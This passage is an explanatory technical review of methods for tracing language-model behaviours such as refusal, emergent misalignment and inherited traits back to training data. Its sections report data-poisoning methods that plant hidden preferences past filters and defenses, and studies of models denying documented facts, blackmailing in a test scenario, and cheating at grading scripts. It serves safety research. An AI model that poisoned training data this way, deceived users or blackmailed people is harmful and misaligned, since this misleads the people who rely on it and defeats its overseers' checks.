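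## Testing whether influential examples are causes

People can draw weaker or stronger conclusions from a list of influential training examples. They might conclude only that the examples are relevant to the behavior. They might trust the scores to predict how retraining the model on different data would change the behavior. Or they might conclude that the examples caused the behavior, so a model trained without them would act differently.

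Suppose a model refuses to explain how to blow up a house, and an attribution method ranks a dialogue in which an assistant declines to help with arson as the most influential training example. Although the dialogue is clearly relevant, deleting it might change nothing, because hundreds of other dialogues train the model to refuse in the same way. The method's scores might also be useless for predicting which training sets produce more refusals.

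Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that different claims about the influence of training data each need their own evidence. A recognizable theme in the top-ranked documents does not establish that the model depends on that theme, and a successful change to the data does not confirm the explanation that led someone to try it. They also treat removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the training mix as separate questions, so an estimate of one effect does not establish the others.

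### Tests of relevance

The simplest test is to mix a few harmful examples into harmless data and see whether an attribution method ranks them first. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, did this with two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral. They fine-tuned each on 20 harmful requests with compliant answers, plus varying numbers of ordinary instructions. Together, the 20 examples raised the share of other harmful requests that Llama 2 complied with from about 0.5%, after training on ordinary instructions alone, to about 90%, after training on a mixture.

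The top-ranked training example for each harmful answer should therefore be one of the 20. The table shows the percentage of cases where this was true for Llama 2 as harmful examples became a smaller share of the data. DataInf is an approximate influence function designed for models fine-tuned with small adapters.

| Method | 50% harmful | 25% harmful | 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients | 95.0 | 29.2 | 0.1 |
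| LiSSA | 95.0 | 40.8 | 0.3 |
| DataInf | 92.5 | 52.5 | 7.3 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 |

In the last column, the gradient methods did no better than picking examples at random, which would be right 8% of the time. When the model explained how to commit insider trading, DataInf ranked a list of ways to recycle paper first. For the other two gradient methods, the top result was an explanation of linear regression that involved pizza.

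Comparing internal representations worked far better, but it measures only resemblance. When 8% of the data was harmful, its top 20 contained only about half of the harmful examples for Llama 2 and 16% for Mistral.

Li and colleagues offer several explanations for the failure. One is that with small adapters, the damped curvature matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, so the influence function reduces to a dot product of gradients. This is consistent with LiSSA and the dot product giving nearly identical results. They also suspect that gradients become unreliable as training converges.

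Their last explanation, that changes in parameters do not track changes in behavior, is less convincing because its evidence measures how far the parameters moved but not in which direction. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning both moved Llama 2's parameters by 0.13, yet only the harmful data made the model comply. An influence function does use the direction, because it multiplies the movement of the parameters by the gradient of the behavior.

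The *DATE-LM* benchmark, which compares attribution methods on several practical tasks, includes a harder version of this test. The test mixes fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations, then adds 66 to 121 examples in which an assistant refuses an unsafe request. These refusals cover the same subjects as the unsafe examples but teach the opposite behavior.

Many methods failed to distinguish the two. Adding the refusals lowered EK-FAC's average score for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.61 to 0.33 on a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect. The score for LESS, which compares the directions of optimizer-adjusted gradients, fell from 0.70 to 0.48, and the score for similarity of representations fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The score for the safety classifier WildGuard barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82.

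This is a serious problem for anyone tracing refusal, since a method that cannot separate examples that teach refusal from examples that teach compliance cannot identify where either behavior came from. Part of the problem may be that the query contained only unsafe examples. A refusal often repeats the topic of the request, so training on it could make some words of a harmful answer more likely. Measuring the difference between refusing and complying might reduce the confusion, but the benchmark did not include that measurement.

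No method did best on every task in *DATE-LM*. For choosing fine-tuning data, neither LESS nor another gradient method beat the average of random selections on any of three target tests. Gradient methods did better at tracing facts. For that task, *DATE-LM* swapped names in the training evidence, for example replacing Microsoft with Google, so that keyword search would lose its usual advantage. For the same Llama model, the best gradient method's top 50 examples then included 58% of the supporting evidence, compared with 24% for keyword search.

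### Removing a known property from the data

In all these tests, the researchers decided in advance which examples should matter. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published an evaluation that checks this assumption by retraining. They picked a property, such as a point of grammar, and used filters to remove every sentence they could find with that property. They then trained one model on all the data and another on the filtered data.

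Next they tested both models on pairs of sentences that differ only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself." They kept the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the removed sentences presumably made the difference. Finally, they ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

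The table gives results for the largest models. The precision figures are for whichever method did best among K-FAC, TrackStar and plain gradient similarity.

| Property | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy with filtered data | Best precision in the top ten | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars," not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?" not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | Up to 51% | About equal |
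| "I'm not playing anymore," not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "The boy hurt himself," not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four points of grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

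The 30% precision may understate how many of the listed sentences mattered, because most of the others had part of the relevant pattern. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" also teaches a model to match a pronoun to a boy. Such sentences may well have contributed, but the team did not retrain without them, so this is unconfirmed.

Keyword search's perfect score on "himself" shows that a method can score perfectly for relevance without using the model. The two test sentences differ by one word, so subtracting their keyword scores presumably leaves little more than a search for that word.

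The facts were harder to isolate. The team removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and also sentences that mentioned just one part if that part was not too common. Accuracy fell by less than four percentage points, but many individual answers changed. Calculating from the published figures, the full Wikipedia model got about 660 of the tested facts right. The filtered model got 261 of these wrong, but it got about 160 right that the full model had missed.

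Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that some gains came from removing distractors. A model without Warsaw in its data, for example, is more likely to name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. They trained each model only once, so ordinary variation between training runs could also explain part of the turnover. Some of the 261 lost facts may therefore be unrelated to the removed sentences, which would make any attribution method look worse than it is.

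Of the sentences K-FAC ranked in the top ten for Wikipedia facts, 66% mentioned only one part of the fact and 19% mentioned both. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team attributes the fragments to scaling every gradient to length 1, which gives extra weight to a single name in a very short text.

These were small models, the small and medium versions of GPT-2, with at most about 350 million parameters and 5.6 billion tokens of training text. The team also chose points of grammar that depend on a few specific words or rare sentence types, which a filter could find. Even in these favorable conditions, about half of the best method's top ten were right for two of the four points of grammar.

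### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between summed attribution scores and the behavior of models retrained on random subsets, ignores what the examples look like. If $\tau_i$ is a method's score for training example *i*, and $F(S_j)$ is the average measured behavior of models trained on subset $S_j$, then

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j} \tau_i\Big\},\, \{F(S_j)\}\Big)$$

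Here ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, and all the subsets are the same size. When there are several queries, researchers average the correlations across them. The library *dattri* (2024) uses 50 subsets, each with half the data. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses 100 subsets and trains several models on each.

Suppose a dataset contains four refusals, A, B, C and D, and an attribution method scores them 5, 3, 2 and 1. A and B are near-copies, so a model that trains on both learns to refuse only one kind of request.

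| Training set | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Harmful requests refused | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 1 | 40% | 6 |
| A and C | 7 | 2 | 80% | 1 |
| A and D | 6 | 3 | 70% | 3 |
| B and C | 5 | 4 | 75% | 2 |
| B and D | 4 | 5 | 60% | 4 |
| C and D | 3 | 6 | 50% | 5 |

The squared differences between predicted and actual ranks add up to 32, so the linear datamodeling score is 1 − 6 × 32/(6 × 35), or 0.09. Without the first row it would be 0.9, so one pair of redundant examples can make a mostly accurate method score close to zero.

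Doubling every $\tau_i$ leaves the ranking unchanged, so a rank correlation does not test whether predicted changes have the right size, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out. Adding the same constant to every $\tau_i$ also leaves the ranking unchanged, because the subsets are all the same size. Even a perfect score of 1 therefore does not show whether a given example makes refusal more or less likely.

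Random variation between training runs lowers the score of any method. Let $V_S$ be the variance in behavior due to the choice of subset, $V_\epsilon$ the variance due to the random seed, and *R* the number of models trained on each subset. For an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the highest score that a perfect method could expect is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_S}{V_S + V_\epsilon/R}}$$

If the seed contributes three times as much variance as the subset, this ceiling is 0.5 with one model per subset and 0.79 with five. Park and colleagues reported lower scores when they trained one model per subset instead of averaging five. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for seed noise, which makes it easier to tell whether a low score comes from a poor attribution method or a noisy test.

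If predictions and results are roughly normally distributed, a method with a score of 0.2 correctly orders two random subsets about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A score of 0.39, which EK-FAC achieved on GPT-2, corresponds to 63%, and a score of 0.98 to 94%. A slight advantage over chance can be useful for choosing thousands of examples, because many errors cancel out, but it is far too weak to justify naming one example as the origin of a refusal.

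Retraining on random subsets also provides little evidence about the effect of removing a whole category of data. If a dataset contains 2,000 refusals of requests for weapons, nearly every random half will contain between 955 and 1,045 of them, so the retrained models would show almost nothing about how a model trained without any would behave.

### Accurate predictions over short stretches of training

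The closest match between attribution and retraining comes from a study of arithmetic. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on a mixture of web text and made-up arithmetic. The arithmetic problems in training required multiplying and then adding, and the test problems reversed that order. The larger model, with 152 million parameters, eventually solved all 200 test problems.

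The team used MAGIC, which differentiates the measured behavior through every training step. They applied it to four 100-step stretches of training, ranging from before the model could solve any test problem to when it could solve most. They then repeated each stretch from the same checkpoint with subsets of the data removed. The median linear datamodeling score was at least 0.86 in all four stretches and at least 0.99 in three. A dot product of gradients from a single checkpoint scored close to zero.

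However, MAGIC failed over a full training run. In the smaller model, with 86 million parameters, the gradient that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step. That compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over 30,518 steps, too large for the computer to represent, and 45% of the attribution scores had no finite value. Limiting the size of the gradient produced finite scores, but their linear datamodeling scores were 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, which chance could explain.

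Rankings of individual blocks of text were also specific to one training run. When the team changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the rank correlation between the old and new scores for the same blocks was at most 0.09. So the method could correctly predict that removing a block would hurt one model, but that prediction would be almost no use for judging the effect on a model from another run.

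The results for whole families of data were more stable. Lee and colleagues continued training from the point where the skill was just appearing, leaving out one family at a time, and compared this with removing an equal number of random blocks. Each figure is an average over three seeds.

| Data removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
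| Single arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Arithmetic written as code | 139 |
| Procedures in words | 144 |

This is strong evidence that the model's success depended on worked examples. But those examples were the only family written in the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them to learn how to set out an answer as well as how to calculate it.

Influence scores alone would not have shown whether worked examples and single facts were helpful on balance. These families took up more than twice their share of both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%, so their scores showed only that the model was sensitive to them.

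### Rewriting influential answers

Luo and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether the examples that influence functions select are also good targets for changes much larger than a slight reweighting. They intervened on 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, and kept the order of the examples fixed across runs.

The researchers mainly tested whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, but they repeated the test for safety refusal with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2. The table gives some of the safety refusal results. "Top examples" are those predicted to support refusal, based on their influence scores. Higher scores in the table are better. XSTest includes harmless requests worded like harmful ones.

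| Change to the fine-tuning data | HarmBench | WildGuard test | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.937 | 0.516 |
| Make top examples refuse | 0.859 | 0.952 | 0.252 |
| Make random examples refuse | 0.844 | 0.917 | 0.504 |
| Make top examples comply | 0.416 | 0.514 | 0.252 |
| Make random examples comply | 0.631 | 0.677 | 0.444 |
| Count top examples twice | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.536 |
| Delete top examples | 0.825 | 0.947 | 0.472 |
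| Delete random examples | 0.806 | 0.921 | 0.600 |

Deleting the most influential examples did not consistently weaken refusal, and counting them twice did not consistently strengthen it, although the influence scores predicted both effects. Rewriting the examples' answers to comply with the requests had a much larger effect. On HarmBench, rewriting random examples lowered the score by 0.21, and choosing the examples by influence lowered it by a further 0.215, so about half the effect came from the selection. On another set of harmful prompts, rewriting the most influential examples had almost the same effect as rewriting random ones.

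Changing the responses in the top examples to refusals improved safety only slightly on these two tests, where the original model already did well, and halved the score on XSTest. Luo and colleagues interpret the drop as a large increase in unnecessary refusals. But the published score on a second set of harmless prompts rose, so it is uncertain how much unnecessary refusals increased.

Rewriting experiments are good evidence that a model is sensitive to what certain examples teach. They are weaker evidence that the original answers taught the model to refuse, because the rewritten answers teach things the original data did not. Luo and colleagues make this distinction and use influence only to decide where to intervene. In the unanswerable-question experiments, rewriting even the examples that supposedly opposed the behavior was often a good way to strengthen it. The influence scores of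 these examples changed sign after their answers were rewritten.

### Web documents about villains

Emergent misalignment seems to build on something models learn in pretraining, so a natural next step is to look for its source in web text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tried this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), using four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Many of these features correspond to a character or tone, such as an "uncensored" assistant, a manipulator or a mocking speaker.

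The features can cause misalignment. When the team strengthened one of them in Gemma 3, up to 62% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Strengthening features picked at random almost never had this effect.

To find where the features came from, the team ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and coercion, and sarcastic political commentary. The team then turned 1,000 selected documents into training examples by adding a suitable prompt to each and cleaning up the text. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini write new prompts and answers on the same content.

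The table gives results for two models at the highest learning rate. The last column is calculated from the published rates, using only the answers that made sense.

| Model and training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Misaligned share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, human-written | 2.3% | 73.3% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2, model-written | 6.3% | 16.3% | 7.5% |
| Gemma 3, human-written | 4.6% | 32.1% | 6.7% |
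| Gemma 3, model-written | 10.4% | 9.6% | 11.5% |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that the human-written documents do not reliably produce emergent misalignment, whereas the model-written dialogues do.

One interpretation is that the attribution was wrong. Like the vector filter, the ranking measures only resemblance. It scores each document by how strongly the document activates a feature. The models' developers have not published their pretraining data, so the team searched other web text and cannot know whether any of the models was trained on these documents. A feature for villains would activate on stories about villains even if the model had learned it mainly from other text.

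The other reading is that fine-tuning is the wrong way to test for a cause in pretraining. A story might teach a base model what villains are like without teaching an assistant to behave like one. Bad advice in a chat format could then connect the assistant to a character the model already knows. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that model-written data may point the model to an existing persona.

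The incoherent answers give some support to this second reading. Long web documents are poor examples of how an assistant should reply, and training on them damaged the models so much that many answers were too incoherent to count as misaligned. Among the coherent answers, the gap in the share of misaligned answers between human-written and model-written data disappears for Gemma 2 and shrinks for Gemma 3. But these shares come from as few as 64 answers, and a badly damaged model may give strange answers for other reasons.

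Dialogues that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the selected documents produced more misalignment than dialogues based on random ones (10.4% versus 4.0% for Gemma 3), so the content mattered. But this would also be true if the selected documents were merely good material for writing villainous dialogue. A direct test would add or remove such documents during pretraining, which the team could not afford. Until someone does that, we know only that the selected text matches the features, not whether it helped create them.

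### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what each test counts as correct. When a model explains insider trading in numbered steps, a training example that lists ways to recycle paper may have made that format more likely. The 2024 test would count the list as an error because it is harmless, while a retraining test might show that it had an effect. A query that compares answers by how harmful they are, as in the bad-advice study, should give less weight to format.

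Removing too few examples can also make an effect hard to detect. Removing the most influential fifth of the bad advice lowered misalignment by only about five percentage points. Luo and colleagues removed 2.5% of their data, an eighth as much. If the effects were proportional, the expected change would be about 0.6 points, which random variation could easily hide. Replacing answers with their opposites is a much stronger intervention than removing the same number of examples.

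Two runs of the same model gave similar rankings in the bad-advice study, while the arithmetic models gave unrelated ones. This difference probably comes from where training started. Fine-tuning runs begin from the same pretrained model, so they start with the same representations of language. Models trained from scratch with different seeds develop their own representations, so the same block of text may affect each model differently. Rankings of individual examples are therefore more likely to carry over between runs for fine-tuning data than for pretraining data.

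Redundant examples can make the linear datamodeling score miss a cause, just as they can hide the effect of deleting a single example. If a model needs any 100 of 1,000 similar refusals to learn to decline a request, a random half of the data will almost always contain at least 100. The score would then measure only noise, even though deleting all 1,000 would remove the behavior.

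## Behavior with no identifiable source example

A search for the training data behind a behavior can find nothing even when the behavior came entirely from that data. The origin may be redundant, meaning that many examples teach the same thing and a fraction of them would have been enough, so methods that remove one example at a time fail. It may also be hidden, meaning that no example visibly shows the behavior. A person or classifier reading the data would then pass over all of it, and methods that look for resemblance would fail too. An origin can be both redundant and hidden.

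### A thousand interchangeable refusals

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 refusals that all teach exactly the same thing. The chance that the model refuses a harmful request depends only on how many of them, *k*, it trains on:

$$p(k) = 1 - e^{-k/100}$$

The model refuses 99.995% of the time when trained on all 1,000 refusals and never refuses when trained on none. The table compares the actual effect of deleting some of the refusals, in percentage points, with the effect predicted by adding up their separate leave-one-out influences.

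| Refusals deleted | Predicted drop in refusal rate | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| 900 | 0.04 | 37 |
| 990 | 0.05 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 100 |

The model's refusals depend completely on the refusal examples in its training data as a group, but no retraining test could detect the effect of deleting just one. Deleting even half of them would lower the refusal rate by less than one point, so a researcher who tried this might conclude that the examples hardly mattered.

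Tracking each example's influence over the course of training does not help much, because a method like TracIn would attribute the behavior mostly to whichever refusal examples happened to come first.

Querying the log-probability of complying instead can help. In this example it is −*k*/100, so each refusal lowers it by 0.01, and the 1,000 effects add up exactly to the total. But all the refusals get the same score, so none stands out as the source. This exact sum also depends on the shape of the curve. If any 100 of the refusals were enough to produce the behavior, every leave-one-out influence would be zero whatever the researcher measured.

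### Attribution decay in image generators

The best evidence that single examples matter less as datasets grow comes from image generators. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, by Dai and Gifford (2024), introduced a way to remove training images from a generator without retraining it. They published the full study in *Nature Communications* in August 2026.

The generator consists of many smaller components, each trained on a different, overlapping part of the data. Switching off every component that trained on an image actually removes the image's influence, rather than estimating the effect of removal, because the remaining components did not train on it. With 20 components, for example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10, so each of 160,000 images could have its own set of 10. If one image's set were switched off, every other image would still have at least one active component that had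 trained on it.

For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford produced the versions that would result from removing each piece of the training data. They measured the distance between the original picture and the version that differed most from it. This distance, the counterfactual radius, is the largest effect that removing any one piece could have had on the picture.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these generators on datasets of 256 to more than 160,000 images, according to the WebWire press release *When AI art has no author*. The radius shrank as an inverse power law, so each tenfold increase in data reduced it by the same factor. With the largest datasets, removing one image, or every image by one artist, often left the generated picture unchanged. They call this attribution decay.

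The decay persisted when the removed share of the dataset was held constant, so it was not just due to each image making up a smaller share of a larger dataset. The same pattern appeared in 1,282 ordinary models trained from scratch. Those models were trained on small sets of handwritten digits, as Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* notes, so the results for large datasets depend on the multi-component design. Combining many components might itself smooth out the effect of a single image.

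Dai reasonably argues that if no single removal changes a picture, it makes little sense to attribute the picture to any one training image. But the picture can still depend on the training images collectively, just as a model's behavior can depend on the 1,000 refusals even if removing any one of them changes nothing. Dai gave an example of such redundancy when Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asked about David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*. A generator trained without the painting might still produce something like it from parodies and other indirect traces.

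The result probably carries over to language models for common behaviors but not for rare facts. A model can learn to apologize from thousands of texts, but a particular person's birthplace may appear in only one. Yu and colleagues found that a model could learn an invented fact from a single document. Grosse and colleagues found that no passage came close to explaining an assistant's answer, which fits the pattern for common behaviors. However, nobody has repeated the image experiment on a large language model.

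The closest parallel is Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, which studied the Olmo models' supervised fine-tuning data. They used several attribution methods to choose examples for removal, then retrained. The filtering had little effect on most behaviors, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid.

Rosser and Lee found one exception, refusal. Perhaps refusals are easier to find because they look alike and come largely from dedicated safety datasets, so a filter can remove most of them at once. The other behaviors may also come less from fine-tuning than the study assumed, and filtering the fine-tuning data cannot remove a behavior that the base model already has. A reader who tried to reproduce one of the study's comparisons got a rate of 69% for the base model, compared with 29% in the study, possibly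 because the questions differed.

### Traits in unrelated data

Experiments on distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, drew wide attention to behavior with hidden origins. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a teacher that liked owls write number sequences. A student trained only on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through data that looked harmless.

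The effect appeared only when teacher and student shared the same base model. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change δ to the base model's parameters, and the student starts from the unchanged base model. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to each parameter. If the student takes one small step toward the teacher's outputs (using squared error and learning rate η), its parameters move by

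$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta\, J^\top J\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta^\top \Delta\theta \approx \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. It may pick up part of the trait, but the calculation does not guarantee that it will pick up any particular trait. If the student has a different base model, δ has no special meaning and the argument fails. The argument also applies only loosely when the teacher's preference for owls comes from a prompt.

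Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small adapter. That paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

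In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a way to pass traits between different model families. They told a teacher model to feel positively about a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer 52,000 ordinary instructions concisely. They then discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, or that a second model judged even slightly approving of it. Most of the remaining answers resembled "59°", the answer to a temperature conversion.

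Student models trained on these answers still acquired the preference. With Gemma 3 as the teacher, the pro-Reagan attack succeeded 96% of the time in a Qwen model, 74% in a Llama model and 6% in Gemma 4. The success rate was zero in all three when the teacher didn't have the preference. Eleven defenses were applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every answer, but none reliably stopped the attack.

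The behavior's origin may be less hidden than it seems. A stricter filter, which used exact knowledge of how the attack worked, flagged a condolence message that began "Oh, love, how dreadful" and a party list that included "bin liners". Both are recognizably British and had passed the original filters. But removing such answers did not stop the attack either.

As one of the defenses, Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five datasets an answer came from. It was right about 30% of the time, against 20% for guessing, which makes it nearly useless for a single answer. Over 1,000 answers, however, guessing would score within a few points of 20%, so a score of 30% would be clearly better than chance. A trait can therefore be easy to detect in a dataset as a whole even if it is barely detectable in any single example.

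### Deleting and rewriting inherited traits

Developers also pass on traits by accident, since they often train one model on the answers of another, the teacher. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For date confusion and blackmail, they found small sets of prompts where replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed the trait, but dropping the same prompts did not. Engels and Nanda still do not know which examples, or which features of those examples, carry the traits.

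Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, reproduced much of this with open models. He had teacher models answer 20,000 prompts sampled to match Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, then trained student models on the answers. The students came from different model families than their teachers, which makes subliminal learning an unlikely explanation.

In the clearest case, the teacher was a Qwen model that denied documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs, and the student was a Llama base model. A classifier flagged only four of the 20,000 conversations as sensitive with regard to China, and Conmy removed them.

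| Model or training data | Documented facts denied |
|---|---|
| Qwen teacher | about 44% |
| Llama student before training | about 1% |
| Student after training on filtered answers | about 35% |
| Student with 660 extra prompts about China, answered by Qwen | 48% |
| Student with the same 660 prompts, answered by a more honest model | about 5% |

Nearly all of the inherited dishonesty came from answers that the classifier did not label as related to China. Conmy notes that conversations about politics in general may be responsible, so the classifier's theme may have been too narrow.

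The blackmail result shows the same contrast between deleting and rewriting that Luo and colleagues saw. After training on a Gemma teacher's answers, an Nvidia model's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 roleplay-related prompts left the rate at 26%, while replacing their answers with ones from a model that rarely blackmails lowered it to 8.7%. Rewriting the roleplay answers was therefore an effective way to reduce blackmail, even though the model did not need them to learn it.

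A teacher's behavior does not always transfer to the student. The same Gemma answers produced almost no blackmail in a smaller Qwen base model, although a different Gemma teacher did pass on its negative emotion to that model. Conmy filtered out about 1,000 conversations for negative emotion, then nearly 2,000, and the student's average score on a ten-point scale hardly changed (0.68 and 0.63). Both scores are low and mostly reflect mild remarks.

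A filter that looks for rule-breaking can fail because the data contains no rule to break. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, used a teacher model that favored gambles and sometimes made up reasons for breaking a rule against them. Student models could learn to rationalize in the same way from dilemmas in which both options were allowed, so no answer was a violation. A reader might still have noticed that the answers favored gambles.

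### Searching for the hidden signal

*GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (November 2026), tests whether attribution can find what these filters miss. It uses the Phantom Transfer data because the correct answer is already known. The results below are from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by an AI model.

For each of four targets, the team had 4,000 poisoned answers, each paired with an answer to the same prompt from a teacher without the planted preference. Gemma 3 was both teacher and student. The team used its gradient-based method, GradDiff, to find the theme of the poisoned data without being given the target. GradDiff returned British spelling for the United Kingdom, devotional language for Catholicism, US politics for Reagan and Soviet history for Stalin. Another method, ActDiff, returned less recognizable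 themes.

GradDiff identified what the poisoned answers had in common, which the earlier filters had failed to do. This does not show that British spelling made the model express fondness for Britain, or explain why it would.

In another experiment, the team knew the target and tried to find the most important answers. They used MAGIC and SwapMagic, their own variant for exchanging poisoned and clean answers. Before any exchange, the student mentioned the target 63% of the time.

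| How the answers were chosen | Mentions after cleaning 1% of the poisoned data | Mentions after poisoning 50% of the clean data |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 61% | 0% |
| By a language-model judge | 54% | 5% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |

If all 4,000 answers contributed equally, replacing 1% of them (40 answers) would lower the mention rate by less than one percentage point, so the influence must be much more concentrated than the data's harmless appearance suggests. Some of the reduction may come from the clean answers the team substituted, since replacing random answers worked better than deleting them.

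The last column shows how much an answer's effect depends on the other answers. A randomly chosen half of the poison had no effect, while the half chosen by SwapMagic had a slightly stronger effect than the full set. SwapMagic's half was therefore enough to plant the preference, but other sets might be too, so the chosen answers may not be the only source.

Rosser and colleagues call Phantom Transfer an unrealistically favorable test, because the effects of small changes to its training data are unusually easy to estimate. Their methods were also slow and expensive, and preliminary attempts in more realistic settings failed. So far, attribution has recovered a hidden preference that researchers planted, but it has not identified the source of an accidental trait like those Engels and Nanda found in Gemini.

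### Interpreting a failed search

A model can learn a behavior from training data that contains almost no examples of it, so failing to find a source for a safe behavior doesn't show that the model worked it out from general principles. Conmy's Llama student learned to deny events in China from another model's answers to unrelated questions. Someone who searched its training data for such denials would have found almost none, and might have concluded that the model reached this position by itself.

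A failed search for source examples is stronger evidence that there are none if the search usually finds them when they exist. Suppose a researcher thinks a refusal is equally likely to have come from specific training examples or to have been derived by the model from a broader principle. If the search would find such examples only 20% of the time when they exist, finding none raises the probability that the model derived the refusal from a principle from 50% to just 56%.

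Group-level attribution can reveal redundant origins because it tests whether the model would still refuse without any dialogues of a given kind, whereas example-level attribution tests the effect of removing one particular dialogue. For the 1,000 refusals, the model would still refuse if one dialogue were removed, but not if all of them were. Neither result can replace the other, and an average score for a group, such as those Matlin and colleagues calculated for topics and formats, does not measure the effect of removing the whole group.

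Removing a group of training examples can give misleading results, so researchers have to compare it with removing a random group of the same size. They also have to decide which examples belong together. When a behavior's source is hidden, the examples share no visible theme to sort by, but developers can group answers by the model that wrote them, as Xiao and Aranguri did with preference data.

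Researchers also can't always divide credit for a behavior between groups of training examples. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, all with a prompt stating that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about the same as before training. When they added clean examples with a normal prompt, so that only 20% of the data showed cheating, the rate rose to 16%.

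The proposed explanation is that the model first associates cheating with the programming task, because the task and the prompt always appear together. Clean examples of similar tasks break that association, so the model links the bad behavior to the prompt instead and shows it elsewhere when the prompt appears. Removing the clean examples would undo the whole increase, and removing the cheating examples presumably would too. The clean examples are therefore part of the behavior's origin, although they contain nothing wrong for a safety filter to flag.

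## Does knowing the origin show that the behavior generalizes?

Suppose a search does succeed. A developer finds the training examples behind a refusal, and a retraining test confirms that the refusal weakens without them. The developer would now like to predict how the model will treat requests that nobody has tested. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Attribution finds the examples that caused the behavior.
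2. What those examples have in common reveals the rule the model learned.
3. The same rule governs the model's behavior on untested inputs.

If all three are true, the behavior will hold wherever the rule applies. For instance, a model's refusal to explain how to blow up a house might depend on hundreds of dialogues in which an assistant declines to help with theft, forgery and assault. The developer would infer that the model has learned not to help people cause harm, and expect it to refuse to help with crimes that appear in none of the dialogues.

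Attribution often fails to find the training examples that caused a behavior, as the retraining tests on planted examples and refusals showed. Even a perfect list of those examples might not reveal the rule the model learned from them, and that rule might not apply to new inputs.

### Many rules fit the same data

Any set of examples fits more than one rule. If a model is trained on a thousand refusals of harmful requests, those requests may all contain words like "steal" or "bomb", so the model could learn to refuse requests that contain those words without learning to recognize harm.

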